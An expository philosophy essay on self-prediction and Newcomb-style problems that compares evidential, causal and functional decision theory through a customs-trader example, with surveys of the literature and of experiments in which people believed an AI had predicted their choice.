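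In the first decision problem, Adam can take one box containing $10 or two boxes containing $10 each. Mr Z, whom Adam knows to be honest and a perfect reasoner, promises him a further $100 if he acts irrationally. Taking one box would normally be irrational, so Adam considers doing that to get the bonus. But a plan that brings in $110 instead of $20 is rational, so it would forfeit the bonus. If he instead takes both boxes as the new "irrational" choice, expecting $120, that plan becomes rational for the same reason, so whichever he chooses, he will immediately wish he had chosen the other.

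Gaifman argues that Adam should ignore the promise and take both boxes for $20. This seems to restart the circle, because if taking both is now the only rational choice, taking one is irrational and should earn the bonus. The Liar paradox returns in a similar way if we declare that "this sentence is not true" is neither true nor false, because the sentence then isn't true, which is what it says. In both cases, Gaifman denies that there was ever anything to evaluate. A person who is trying to choose well can't use the promise as a way of earning $100, even though it appears to describe one.

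The parallel with the Liar isn't exact, because the Liar has no truth value for anyone, while an onlooker can check afterwards whether Adam acted irrationally. If Adam took one box on a whim, he would get the $100, probably to his surprise. Tossing a coin to decide wouldn't help him, since he would be choosing the toss for a reason.

In a friendlier version of the puzzle, Mr Z offers Adam the $100 for acting rationally. Adam takes both boxes, expects the bonus and gets it. He still shouldn't pay a locksmith $11 to open the second box, because paying $11 to get $10 is irrational and would lose him the bonus. The promise gives him no extra reason to do anything, even when it comes true.

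The second problem is more realistic. Clive asks Eve to lend him $1,000 and promises to pay it back in a couple of weeks with $500 interest. Eve is inclined to agree. Then she meets Cassandra, who is known for predicting people's behaviour accurately. Cassandra warns her that Clive will probably break his promise, and predicts that Eve will lend him the money anyway. Eve assigns a utility of 0 to not lending. To evaluate lending, she combines her own probabilities with Cassandra's, weighting them by Cassandra's track record.

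| Result of lending | Utility | Eve's probability | Cassandra's probability | Mixture, weight 0.8 on Cassandra | Mixture, weight 0.7 on Cassandra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clive repays with interest | 13 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Clive repays without interest | 7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| The money is lost | −16 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Expected utility of lending | | 8.9 | −3.3 | −0.86 | 0.36 |

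Eve starts with a weight of 0.8 on Cassandra, so lending is worth −0.86 and she should refuse. But refusing would make Cassandra's prediction about her false. That would lower Cassandra's weight to 0.7 and make lending worth 0.36, so Eve should lend. But lending would make the prediction true and raise the weight above 0.8, so she should refuse. Eve should lend when the weight is below about 0.73 and refuse when it is above, but either choice moves the weight to where she should make the other.

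The problem doesn't depend on these particular utilities. Suppose instead that Eve follows anyone who has been right at least 80 per cent of the time over five or more predictions, and otherwise follows her own inclination, which is to lend. Cassandra has been right seven times out of eight. If Eve refuses, Cassandra's record becomes seven out of nine, or 78 per cent, which is below the threshold, so Eve should have lent. If Eve lends, the record becomes eight out of nine, or 89 per cent, so Eve should have listened to Cassandra.

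Gaifman avoids the circularity by leaving Cassandra's prediction about Eve out of the calculation. Eve can't use an expert's advice to guide a choice and also use that choice as evidence of how good the expert is. The weight therefore stays at 0.8, and she refuses. The failed prediction goes into the record for Eve to use next time.

A milder problem arises with an adviser whose predictions about Eve come true because she believes him. Gaifman calls him Jonah, after the prophet. Suppose Jonah also warns Eve against lending, his weight is just below 0.73, and he predicts she will follow his advice. If she does, his record improves, his weight may rise above 0.73, and his advice turns out to have been worth following. This is consistent but circular, because her reason for following the advice would depend on her having followed it.

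Some theories of choice would avoid part of Eve's trouble without Gaifman's rule. An EDT agent evaluates lending by supposing that she lends, which puts Cassandra's weight above 0.8 and the value of lending below −0.86. Refusing is worth 0, so she refuses and stops there. She may still feel the regret that Gaifman describes, because once she has refused, the reduced weight makes lending look better.

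### The acyclicity principle

Gaifman draws a general rule from these cases, the acyclicity principle, and thinks it applies even where there is no risk of paradox. Under this principle, an agent's reasons for choosing an option may refer to any of the options open to her, but may not refer in an essential way to her choosing among them. Eve may consider what would happen to the money if she lent it, but not what her decision to lend it would prove about Cassandra. An agent's forecast of her own choice also refers to her choosing, so the principle excludes it from deliberation, as Spohn and Levi wanted.

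He makes an exception for signalling. Someone may drive to the airport to meet a friend who needs no help, just so that she knows he chose to come. His choice is part of his reason for going, but only because he wants her to know about it. The principle likewise allows a trader to declare a shipment so that customs will think of her as honest.

Gaifman also allows several ordinary kinds of self-forecast, because he doesn't count them as forecasts of a choice. If the trader decides to toss a coin, she has already made her choice, and the odds of heads concern the coin. If a friend who knows her costs calculates faster and tells her, "You'll declare", she can use the friend as a calculator. And when someone says there is a 60 per cent chance she will accept a job, Gaifman suggests treating her as having handed the decision to a partner who acts on feeling and whose habits she knows well. This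 suggestion seems strained, since most people who say such things believe they are still deciding.

The principle also has a version in terms of probability. Some events are ones on which, in the agent's judgement, her choice has no bearing. Gaifman requires her choice and those events to be probabilistically independent:

P(event | act) = P(event), for every act she could choose.

Without this requirement, if hiding were more probable given that the office had put her on last night's list, she could reason backwards from any information about the list to a forecast of her own choice. The equation is more demanding than it looks, because the agent has to decide first what her choice bears on and then make her probabilities fit. Eve has to treat the success of Cassandra's prediction about her as independent of Cassandra's record, even though that record would normally be the best reason to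 expect the prediction to succeed.

Hájek would resist this last step. Gaifman had earlier defined an expert for someone as a source whose probabilities that person adopts on learning them. If Cassandra is an expert on what Eve will do and tells Eve that she will probably lend, Eve should apparently adopt that probability, even if she is still deliberating.

### How much of the thesis survives

Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions*, takes a middle position. He agrees that "I am likely to do this, so I should do it" is always bad reasoning, but he doesn't think we need to ban act probabilities to prevent it, since they cancel out when we calculate expected utility. He also regards a person's intentions as beliefs about what she will do that help make themselves true, so an agent who had no such beliefs while deliberating could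 not form an intention gradually.

Hájek argues, against the strong thesis, that someone deliberating over a menu can surely judge that she is more likely to have red wine than red wine followed by port, and more likely to have either than a glass of petrol. If the thesis were true, the probabilities she had in the afternoon would disappear when she opened the menu and come back when she ordered, although she had learned nothing that undermined them. This would break the usual rule that probabilities change only in response to evidence. The thesis would also imply that the other diners could forecast her order but she could not, although she knows more about her own inclinations than they do.

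Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, answer that gaps of this kind are common and harmless. An airport arrivals board shows no time for a flight while its flaps are turning. If Miss Marple was 75 per cent confident at noon that the butler did it, and is now pacing the garden, thinking over new evidence, it would be misleading to report her confidence as 75 per cent or any other figure. Deciding also updates one's beliefs, in this case about what one will do, and it takes time.

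This answer makes the gap look accidental, since a faster mind would hardly have one. Liu and Price find a deeper reason for it in the work of the philosopher Richard Moran. Someone who asks herself whether she believes it is raining usually considers whether it is raining, rather than studying her own psychology. Philosophers call this transparency, and it applies to acts as well. A guest at a bed and breakfast can tell the owner whether he wants toast today and, separately, whether he expects to order it tomorrow. But if the owner asks whether he wants toast today and whether he expects to order it today, he can answer the second question only by answering the first.

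The guest could have a phone in his pocket that predicts his breakfast order from his past behaviour. Liu and Price accept this, but say that the phone isn't part of the agent, because it takes no responsibility for his decision. On their account, deliberation excludes a forecast that he bases on evidence about himself as if he were someone else, but allows a belief about what he will do that he reaches by deciding, even provisionally. They therefore think that Joyce and Levi largely agree, and that much of the dispute is about what words such as "deliberation" and "agent" mean.

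This is the most defensible form of the thesis, but it is much weaker than Spohn's. It explains why the trader can't decide whether to hide goods by asking how often she has done so before. It doesn't show that she loses that information when she starts to deliberate, or that she would be irrational to consider it.

### Defying a prediction

In *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, Askell (2019) imagines researchers with a machine that predicts what people will do next with 99 per cent accuracy. One of their subjects, Bob, dislikes forecasts of his acts. If someone tells him that the probability of his doing something is 50 per cent or more, he doesn't do it, and if the figure is below 50 per cent, he does. The machine is as accurate with Bob as with anyone else until the researchers decide to show him its prediction.

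Askell describes the resulting conflict as three assumptions that can't all be true: one process always predicts accurately, another always acts contrary to the prediction it receives, and the two can run together with the first passing its prediction to the second. In computer science, a similar argument shows that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. There we give up the accurate predictor. In stories about time travellers who try to kill their own grandfathers, we usually conclude that the attempt must fail. Askell finds it hard to believe that anything would stop Bob from defying a prediction someone else shows him. It is better to accept that we can't always predict an agent's act, even if we know everything about him and he never chooses at random.

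Bob acts with probability 1 if the announced figure is below 0.5 and with probability 0 otherwise, so his response jumps over the diagonal and no announced figure matches the probability that he acts. If he tossed a fair coin to decide whenever the researchers showed him exactly 0.5, that one forecast would be correct. The failure does not require free will or deliberation. A lamp wired to switch off when a display reads "on" and to switch on when it reads "off" would make the display's forecast wrong just as reliably. Bob's case is therefore good evidence for a limit on announced forecasts, but little support for the view that deliberation excludes self-prediction.

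The machine is accurate again if its predictions are kept secret, so a customs office could predict even a rebellious trader as long as she never sees its list. She can't hide her own forecast from herself in the same way. Askell also imagines a version of Bob who predicts his own acts and likes to do the opposite. It is more plausible that he would fail to rebel in this case, because he might be unable to avoid predicting his act accurately in the moment between forming an intention and carrying it out.

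Such a person also raises a difficulty for Joyce. Askell argues that if Bob enjoys proving forecasts wrong, then what he or others expect him to do is a good reason to do something else. Gaifman's exception for signalling would presumably let Bob defy the researchers' forecast, since he aims to affect what they believe about his choice, but it would not let him defy his own.

### Forecasting an authority through oneself

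At the gate, the dispute makes no difference to what the trader should do. Using only conditional forecasts, she compares 70 for hiding with 40 for declaring, and declares. But the dispute does affect what else she can work out while she is deciding. If she thinks there is a 0.2 chance that she will hide, she can set aside 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 40 = 46 for the trip. Hájek would let her do that calculation now, while Spohn and Levi would have her wait until she has made up her mind, when the figure will be either 70 or 40.

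If the office bases its prediction on what she expects, as in the FixDT example, she has to compare several beliefs about what she will do and adopt one. The strong thesis forbids this, but Liu and Price's version seems to permit it, because adopting the belief that she will hide is a way of deciding to hide and doesn't rest on evidence about her past.

Last night's list is the hardest case, and it affects CDT more than EDT, because CDT uses the overall probability that the office predicted hiding. Hájek observes that when acts and predictions are correlated, an agent with no probabilities for her acts can't have this overall probability either. Joyce maintains that CDT doesn't require an agent to predict her own acts. Both claims can be right, because CDT doesn't specify where the overall probability should come from. But if the trader has that probability and also knows how well the office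 predicts, she can work out her own probability of hiding from the two.

If the office never errs, the probability that it predicted hiding equals her probability of hiding, h. Under the suspicion rule, CDT then gives hiding an expected cost of 10 + 60h. She should hide if h is below 0.5 and declare if it is above. She can't apply the formula if Spohn and Levi are right that she has no value for h. If their critics are right that she has one, it will still change as she makes up her mind.

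The trader's forecast of her own choice matters less with the less accurate office described earlier, which predicted hiding for half of the traders who hid and for one in 82 of those who declared. However likely she thinks she is to hide, the probability that the office predicted hiding is at most 0.5, so the cost of hiding under CDT never exceeds 40 and she can hide without settling on a forecast of herself.

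Gaifman's independence requirement would remove the self-forecast. If the trader judges that her choice has no bearing on the list, she must use the same probability for both acts. If she used 0.1, EDT would give 16 for hiding, as CDT did earlier, instead of 40. But she would have to disregard the fact that half of the traders who hid were on the list. Gaifman doesn't think a choice lacks bearing on an event just because the event is in the past. He held that enough evidence from repeated trials of Newcomb's problem could justify treating a past event as one that the choice bears on. The trader therefore can't choose between 16 and 40 until she has decided whether hiding has any bearing on a list that customs drew up the night before.

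## Choosing after the authority has predicted the choice

In Newcomb's problem, an agent chooses after someone has predicted her choice. Nozick named the problem after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised it. The agent may take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. The predictor has already examined her. He put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he predicted that she would take only that box, and left it empty if he predicted that she would take both. She knows these rules and that he is usually right, but she doesn't know what he predicted.

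| | He predicted one box | He predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let R be the predictor's accuracy, meaning the probability that he predicted her act correctly, given whichever act she chooses. (As Levi warned, this is not the same as the share of his predictions that come true.) EDT values the two acts as follows:

One box: R × 1,000,000

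Both boxes: 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

Taking one box is worth more when 2,000,000R is greater than 1,001,000, which means R is above 0.5005, slightly better than a coin toss. At R = 0.9, taking one box is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $101,000. CDT recommends taking both boxes at any accuracy, because the agent can't now affect what is in the opaque box and taking the other box adds $1,000.

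Nozick thought that people would disagree only if the predictor was almost certain to be right, and he presumed that at an accuracy of 0.6 everyone would take both boxes. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, thinks many people would still take one. An EDT agent would, since at that accuracy her expected payoff is $600,000 from one box and $401,000 from both.

### The trader's version

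In the original customs case, hiding was cheaper if the office left the trader alone, and declaring was cheaper if it inspected her. Changing the costs and the inspection rule gives the case the structure of Newcomb's problem. Customs now holds every shipment it inspects, which costs the trader 100 whether or not she declared it. Declaring costs 10 instead of 40. The office still works from last night's list, but it now inspects if and only if it predicts hiding.

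| | Office predicted declaring | Office predicted hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Declare | 10 | 110 |
| Hide | 0 | 100 |

If the office has accuracy R, then under EDT declaring has an expected cost of 10 + 100(1 − R) and hiding has an expected cost of 100R. Declaring is cheaper when R is above 0.55. At an accuracy of 0.8, declaring costs 30 and hiding costs 80, so an EDT trader declares.

The threshold is higher than Newcomb's because the sure amount, x, is larger relative to the amount that depends on the prediction, z. An agent following EDT gives up x when R is above (1 + x/z)/2. Newcomb's ratio of 1 to 1,000 gives a threshold of 0.5005, and the trader's ratio of 10 to 100 gives 0.55.

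A CDT trader hides. If q is her probability that the office predicted hiding, declaring costs 10 + 100q and hiding costs 100q, so hiding saves 10 whatever q is. She doesn't need a value for q, so it doesn't matter here whether she can forecast her own choice.

### The two arguments

The case for hiding is an argument from dominance:

1. The list is already complete, and nothing the trader does now can change it.
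2. If her name is on it, hiding costs 100 and declaring costs 110.
3. If her name is not on it, hiding costs nothing and declaring costs 10.
4. If one act is better in every possible state, and the agent's choice has no effect on which state is actual, she should choose that act.
5. So she should hide.

The case for declaring is an argument from expected outcomes:

1. The cost of an act is the average of its possible costs, weighted by their probabilities given that she performs it.
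2. Given that she hides, the probability that her name is on the list is 0.8. Given that she declares, it is 0.2.
3. So hiding has an expected cost of 80 and declaring has one of 30.
4. She should choose the act with the lower expected cost.
5. So she should declare.

Both arguments are valid, and the two sides agree on the facts about the office. They differ, as before, over which probabilities to use. Everyone agrees that dominance reasoning must be restricted, because otherwise it would imply that the student in the earlier example should not study for his exam. Causal theorists apply it only where the act has no effect on the state. The act has no effect on the list, so they accept premise 4 of the first argument. Evidential theorists apply it only where the act is also no evidence about the state, but here the act is evidence about the list.

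Nozick tried to strengthen the dominance argument by imagining a friend who can see into the back of the opaque box. The trader's friend could be a clerk who has read the list. Whatever he read, he would want her to hide. If he told her what was on the list, even an EDT trader would hide, since she could no longer learn anything about it from her own choice. She knows all this before he speaks, so it seems that she should hide without asking him. Neal discusses a similar argument from the philosopher John Pollock, in which a genetic test would reveal the prediction.

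Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, replies that the agent faces a different problem once she gets the information, because her act is no longer a sign of what the predictor did. Anyone who says this difference cannot matter is assuming that CDT is correct. The reply is consistent but has an awkward consequence. Suppose the office is just as accurate about traders who talk to the clerk. Those who listen to him go on to hide, and customs holds 80 per cent of their shipments. An EDT trader who foresees this would pay up to 50 not to hear what the clerk knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on CDT cites a 2024 result by Nielsen that only CDT respects the value of information.

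Neal's own case for two-boxing starts from a medical example. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but that a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Nearly everyone agrees that someone who enjoys smoking should smoke, even though smoking is evidence that she has the lesion. Supporters of EDT usually give the tickle defence, which says that she already has this evidence from her craving. Neal therefore changes the example so that everyone has the same craving and the lesion inclines people towards a decision rule that favours smoking. She then has no separate symptom to notice, and he still thinks she should smoke. This version is more like Newcomb's problem, but it is also more disputed. Ahmed thinks it absurd that a lesion could work this way, and someone who already one-boxes may choose not to smoke.

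### "Why aren't you rich?"

One-boxers usually leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand. One-boxers therefore ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so clever. Traders who declare could make much the same argument. Suppose 1,000 traders declare, 1,000 hide, and the office predicts each group with 80% accuracy.

| | On the list | Not on the list | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
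| Declare | 200 pay 110 | 800 pay 10 | 30 |
| Hide | 800 pay 100 | 200 pay 0 | 80 |

The usual reply is that the averages compare people who had different opportunities. Most of the hiders were on the list before they chose, and declaring would have cost each of them 10 more. Hiders did better than declarers both among traders on the list and among those not on it. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who set out an early version of CDT in 1978, concluded that people who behave irrationally can do well if a good predictor chooses to reward them for it.

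Slezak (2005) argues in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion* that the two-boxer's reply is circular, because calling behaviour irrational when it reliably earns a fortune only repeats the two-boxer's conclusion. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, says he gave the same reply for decades before it came to sound self-pitying to him. But the objection is also circular, because it relies on the averages of 30 and 80, which EDT uses and the causal theorist has already explained why she wouldn't use.

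Neal describes an "impersonal" version in which the objection loses its force. The office makes one prediction for a whole port, and inspects everyone if most traders hide and nobody if most declare. A trader knows that either 80 or 20 per cent of the port's traders hide, thinks the two equally likely, and considers herself typical. If she hides, that is evidence that most traders hide, and the probability of an inspection rises to 0.8. EDT again gives costs of 80 for hiding and 30 for declaring, so she declares. However, everyone in her port faces the same response, so the hiders there always pay 10 less than the declarers.

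A defender of EDT could reply by pooling many ports. If half of them have mostly hiders and half have mostly declarers, the hiders pay 80 on average and the declarers pay 30, as before. But it is hard to see why a trader should care about that average when every declarer in her own port pays 10 more than every hider there. The impersonal case doesn't refute EDT, but it shows that the answer to the question about riches depends on which people one compares.

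### Choosing before the prediction

Both theories agree about what the trader should want while the office is still drawing up its list. Suppose she can sign a contract with a carrier who refuses undeclared goods, and the office would learn about it as imperfectly as it learns about everything else. She expects to pay 30 with the contract and 80 without it, because without it she will hide her goods. A CDT trader would therefore pay up to 50 for the contract, since signing it now affects what the office predicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box even if one-boxing is itself irrational when the time comes. Under CDT, then, a two-boxer makes the right choice but should have cultivated the disposition to one-box beforehand.

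Spohn argues that a causal theorist should take one box, using Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle to make the case. A scientist offers $10,000 to anyone who, by midnight, intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day that causes a few hours of sickness. A scanner checks the intention. The reward doesn't depend on drinking the toxin, so by noon there is no reason to drink it, and anyone who foresees this will find it hard to form the intention. Spohn's answer is to decide before midnight to drink, where deciding includes refusing to reconsider. That single decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, and it is worth making because the $10,000 outweighs the sickness.

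Spohn thinks Newcomb's problem has the same structure. In the usual causal graph, the prediction and the act each have an arrow to the money, and nothing connects the act with the prediction. Spohn adds the decision as a separate node, with one arrow to the act and one to the prediction. In his graph, a decision to one-box helps to cause the million, and no arrow runs backwards in time.

The difficulty is that the agent may hear about the boxes only after the predictor has filled them. Spohn suggests that a rational person was committed to one-boxing all along and discovers this when she deliberates, much as she had an opinion about whether polar bears live in Africa before anyone asked her. He admits this may be the weak part of his account. Neal seems right to object that people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different conclusion. If the trader really is still open to hiding, the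 trader has made no earlier decision that the office could have detected.

The agent also can't benefit from committing to one box and then take both, because a reliable predictor would foresee that plan. Slezak makes this criticism of the philosopher Simon Burgess, who proposed in 2004 that an agent could influence the prediction by committing to one-boxing. The criticism doesn't affect Spohn, whose agent carries out her decision.

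Functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, does not require the earlier commitment. The agent can wait until the morning of the choice to ask which output of her decision procedure would lead to the best results, counting everything that depends on that procedure. If the office predicted her choice by working through the same procedure, one output determines both the prediction and the act, and declaring is the better output.

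FDT sometimes requires an agent to give up money it can see. Neal notes that Yudkowsky and Soares would take one box even if both boxes were transparent. A trader in the equivalent position would see that her name wasn't on the list and still pay 10 to declare. Critics regard that as paying for something she already has. Supporters answer that a trader whose procedure led her to hide in that situation would probably have found her name on the list. It is also unclear how she should work out what would have followed from a different output, since a fixed procedure with fixed inputs can produce only one. And an office that bases its prediction on her age and home port doesn't run her procedure, so FDT gives her a reason to declare only if the procedure has somehow affected that evidence.

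### How the causal graph decides which theory pays

Sjölander complains that philosophers often say one theory does better than another in Newcomb's problem without saying what doing better means. He proposes comparing the average utility under each theory if a government could get everyone to follow it. His causal graph has no arrow from the act to the prediction, which is made before the act. It may have an arrow from the agent's decision theory to the prediction, because the predictor might pick up on signs the theory produces, such as eye movements or neural activity.

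In the customs case, every trader would declare under EDT and hide under CDT. If the government switches everyone from EDT to CDT, the probability that a trader is predicted to hide rises by some amount Δ. The switch saves each trader 10 and adds 100Δ to her expected inspection costs, so CDT does better if Δ is less than 0.1. In general, CDT does better if Δ is less than x/z.

The office's past accuracy doesn't determine Δ. Suppose that half the traders currently hide and that the office predicts both groups with an accuracy of 0.8. If it relies on nervous behaviour that comes from following CDT, inspections might fall to 20 per cent of shipments if all traders switched to EDT and rise to 80 per cent if they all switched to CDT. Δ is then 0.6, and the average costs are 30 under EDT and 80 under CDT. But if the office relies only on age and home port, it keeps inspecting half of all shipments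 after either switch. The average costs are then 60 under EDT and 50 under CDT. In that case, EDT's forecast of 30 is correct while some traders hide and others declare, but wrong once they all declare.

A theory that randomizes sometimes beats both. If each trader hides with probability p and this leads the office to inspect with probability p², her expected cost is 10(1 − p) + 100p². The minimum is 9.75, at p = 0.05, slightly less than the 10 she would pay by always declaring.

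Sjölander's test makes part of the dispute precise, but it tests which theory a government should teach. A CDT trader can agree that the government should teach everyone EDT and still choose to hide rather than declare this morning, because her choice doesn't alter what it taught her or what the office predicted. Someone who thinks the right act is whatever the best policy requires will say she should declare. The graph can show which theory produces lower costs, but not whether her act should be judged by that comparison.

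### Could an authority predict this well?

Some philosophers think this debate is pointless because nobody could face such a predictor. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that no conceivable situation fits the whole story. José Luis Bermúdez examined the supposed real-life examples in 2018 and concluded that none was a true Newcomb problem. He challenged those who use the problem against EDT to describe a case fully and explain how a rational agent could acquire the probabilities it requires.

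Slezak also thinks the predictor is impossible, and compares the problem to Escher's drawing of a staircase that always goes up and ends where it began. On his account, the agent is playing a game against herself, with the predictor as a kind of mirror, so there is no right choice to find. The only brain state that matters is the one in which she decides, and it doesn't exist yet when the predictor acts. This argument might rule out an infallible predictor, but it doesn't rule out one who is right 80 per cent of the time, since someone's earlier state can be good evidence of a later decision without being identical to it.

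Neal responds to Bermúdez's challenge by describing a predictor who sorts people into categories and knows how often each category takes one box. The categories could combine ordinary facts such as place of birth, height and whether someone has studied philosophy. In one example, 80 per cent of people belong to a group in which 5 per cent take one box, and the other 20 per cent belong to a group in which 55 per cent do. If the predictor always predicts the more common choice in each group, he predicts correctly for 73 per cent of one-boxers and 89 per cent of two-boxers. To be equally accurate about both, he predicts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 14 per cent of the larger one. He is then correct for 77 per cent of each, far above 0.5005. The same method could reach the trader's threshold of 0.55, and a customs office that sorted traders by their goods, route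 and past conduct would be a predictor of this kind.

Before he has become a real predictor, the predictor has to observe people who think they are facing one, so that he can learn how each group behaves. Neal suggests that the predictor could lie about his record and bribe people to vouch for it. He would also have to find an accuracy that remains true after he announces it, because people may choose differently when they hear 0.7 than when they hear 0.6. The announced accuracy is therefore another consistent forecast. Neal expects that such an accuracy above 0.5005 almost certainly exists, but grants that this is an empirical question.

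It is harder to ensure that each participant should apply the stated accuracy to herself. If a trader knows her category and how often the office predicts hiding for people in it, she learns nothing more about the list from her choice, and she should hide according to EDT as well as CDT. The problem remains if she doesn't know her category, or knows it but not what its members tend to choose. Neal calculates that if the overall accuracy is 0.7 and there are two equally common categories, and she has no idea how they differ, she should believe that the prediction about her is correct with probability 0.7. If one category includes 80 per cent of people, the figure is about 0.72 for its members and 0.63 for the others.

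Stronger opinions about the categories can make a bigger difference. In Neal's most lopsided example, a member of the smaller category should assign a probability of 0.769 to the prediction being correct if she takes one box, but only 0.287 if she takes both. Her probability that the opaque box is full is therefore 0.769 if she takes one box and 0.713 if she takes both, a gap of 0.056. EDT would still recommend one box at Newcomb's stakes, where a gap of 0.001 is enough. The trader would need a gap of 0.1, so with the same probabilities she would hide.

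Real people know far more about themselves than their category, including how their deliberation is going. Neal accepts that this makes it hard to guarantee that the problem arises in practice, and claims only that we can easily imagine it without fantastic elements. His paper meets much of Bermúdez's challenge by explaining where the correlation comes from and showing that idealized agents could reasonably have the required probabilities, but it does not show that an actual participant would.

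Neal doubts that statistics could make a predictor almost perfect, and thinks the predictor would have to simulate the person's thoughts. If a simulation would have the same experiences as the person, as functionalists about consciousness believe, then whoever is deciding can't tell whether she is the person or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, so even CDT recommends taking one box. This result depends on a disputed theory of consciousness and on a technology that may never exist.

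There is also a little evidence about ordinary prediction. In 1992, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had used their earlier answers to predict whether they would take one box or two. The program did not exist. In the experiment, 65 per cent of people took one box. They later found a simple rule, based on the earlier answers, that would have correctly predicted the choices of 70 per cent of one-boxers and 71 per cent of two-boxers. Neal points out that these figures are probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky chose and tested the rule on the same 40 people.

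### What people do when they think they are predictable

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards*, ran four preregistered online studies with 1,305 participants. In the basic task, Box A held $1 and Box B held either $3 or nothing. The researchers told participants that an AI system had predicted their choice and had put $3 in Box B only if it predicted they would take that box alone. They did not say how accurate the system was. At these stakes, EDT recommends taking Box B alone only if the agent estimates the system's accuracy at above two thirds.

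In the first study, 41 of the 100 people told about an AI prediction took one box, compared with 26 of the 100 told that a random wheel had determined the contents of Box B. The second study had 601 participants, some of whom first chatted with a chatbot about how they make decisions. In the AI-prediction conditions, 42 per cent took one box with the chat and 45 per cent without it, compared with 15.3 per cent in both random conditions.

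Pooling the two studies gave an odds ratio of 3.39 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). The odds of one-boxing, meaning the number of one-boxers divided by the number of two-boxers, were 3.39 times as high when participants believed that an AI had predicted their choice. The share of participants who took one box increased by a smaller factor. The effect differed between the studies, with an odds ratio of about 2 in the first and at least 4 in the second.

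The third study gave 303 people three imaginary situations. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer the participant a job, based on a prediction of whether she will go to interviews elsewhere. Across the three situations, people made the choice equivalent to one-boxing 10.6 per cent of the time when there was no prediction, 26.7 per cent when an AI had made one and 36.6 per cent when human experts had. The effect is therefore not limited to AI predictions, although these participants had no money at stake.

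In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result of each. For half of them, the supposed AI always predicted one-boxing, and one-boxing stayed roughly constant. For the rest, it always predicted two-boxing, and one-boxing fell from about 52 per cent to 31 per cent. The accuracy of its two-boxing predictions therefore rose from 48.5 to 69.3 per cent, although the system was not learning. Naito and Shirado describe this as self-fulfilling. A simpler explanation is that people who kept finding Box B empty learned to take the dollar, but that doesn't explain why 31 per cent still took one box in the last round, twice the rate in the second study's random conditions.

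None of the systems made a real prediction. In the first study's AI condition, Box B always contained $3, so the two-boxers earned $4 and the one-boxers $3. Naito and Shirado calculate that one-boxing reduced earnings by 10.7 per cent if the system always predicted one-boxing and by 42.9 per cent if it always predicted two-boxing. Each one-boxer gave up $1, which was a quarter of the $4 available in the first case and all of the $1 available in the second.

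The results show that many people will give up a small sum because they believe something has predicted their choice, but it is less clear how they reason. In the second study, participants in the AI conditions estimated the system's accuracy at 62 or 63 per cent on average. This is below two thirds, so an EDT agent with the average estimate would have taken both boxes. One-boxers' estimates also did not differ significantly from two-boxers', although we would expect a difference if participants were applying EDT's formula. Naito and Shirado suggest that people also vary in how far they treat their act as carrying out something they were already going to do. A model that includes this tendency fits the choices best, but the data do not establish that talk of AI strengthens it. The one-boxers in the random conditions are further grounds for caution, since neither theory gives them a reason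 to leave the dollar behind.

These experiments could not settle which choice is rational even if every participant had taken one box. EDT and CDT are both compatible with people making mistakes, and they differ on whether an act's value as evidence should count in its favour. Replacing the pretend predictor with an accurate one would not resolve this, because defenders of CDT already accept that one-boxers would earn more on average if the predictor were accurate enough.

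## Choices that become worse, or better, once they are expected

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes gets the agent $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the predictor did, so a CDT agent can choose without working out how likely each prediction is. In other problems, the better act depends on the prediction, and the agent's choice is evidence of what was predicted.

*Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper 1978) discusses the best-known case, Death in Damascus, which comes from literature. Death plans to collect a man at midnight, and the man, who is now in Damascus, knows it. He can stay there or travel to Aleppo, and he will survive if Death looks for him in the wrong city. Death is good at predicting where people will be. Once the man decides on either city, he has evidence that Death will be there, so he would be safer in the other.

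In Egan's Psychopath Button, from *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (a 2005 draft that he published in 2007), only one of the two acts is dangerous. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would prefer a world without them, but he would much rather live among them than die, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Before he decides, he thinks he probably isn't a psychopath. Under CDT, he uses that probability to evaluate both acts, so he should press. Under EDT, he evaluates pressing by the probability that he is a psychopath given that he presses, so he should not press. Egan thinks pressing is plainly irrational. *Egan and Agents*, which defends a revised form of EDT, reports that philosophers without training in decision theory mostly agreed with him in informal polls.

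The trader faces a choice like Paul's if customs works from last night's list and her costs are the original 40 for declaring and 100 for a hidden shipment that customs inspects.

| Expected cost | Office predicted hiding | Office predicted declaring |
|---|---|---|
| Declare | 40 | 40 |
| Hide, suspicion rule | 70 | 10 |
| Hide, easy-target rule | 10 | 70 |

In the Newcomb version, hiding was better by 10 in both columns. Here it is better by 30 in one column and worse by 30 in the other, so the dominance argument does not apply.

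In Egan's other example, Mary is deciding whether to shoot Alfred. A hit is worth 10 to her, a miss −10 and not shooting 0. She has practised and thinks she would probably hit him, but she knows that most people who attempt murder have a brain lesion that also spoils their aim. Suppose her probability that she would hit him if she shot is 0.8 overall, and 0.3 given that she shoots. Under CDT, the value of shooting is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, while under EDT it is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4. Mary can consistently hold both probabilities only if her probability of shooting is at most 2/7.

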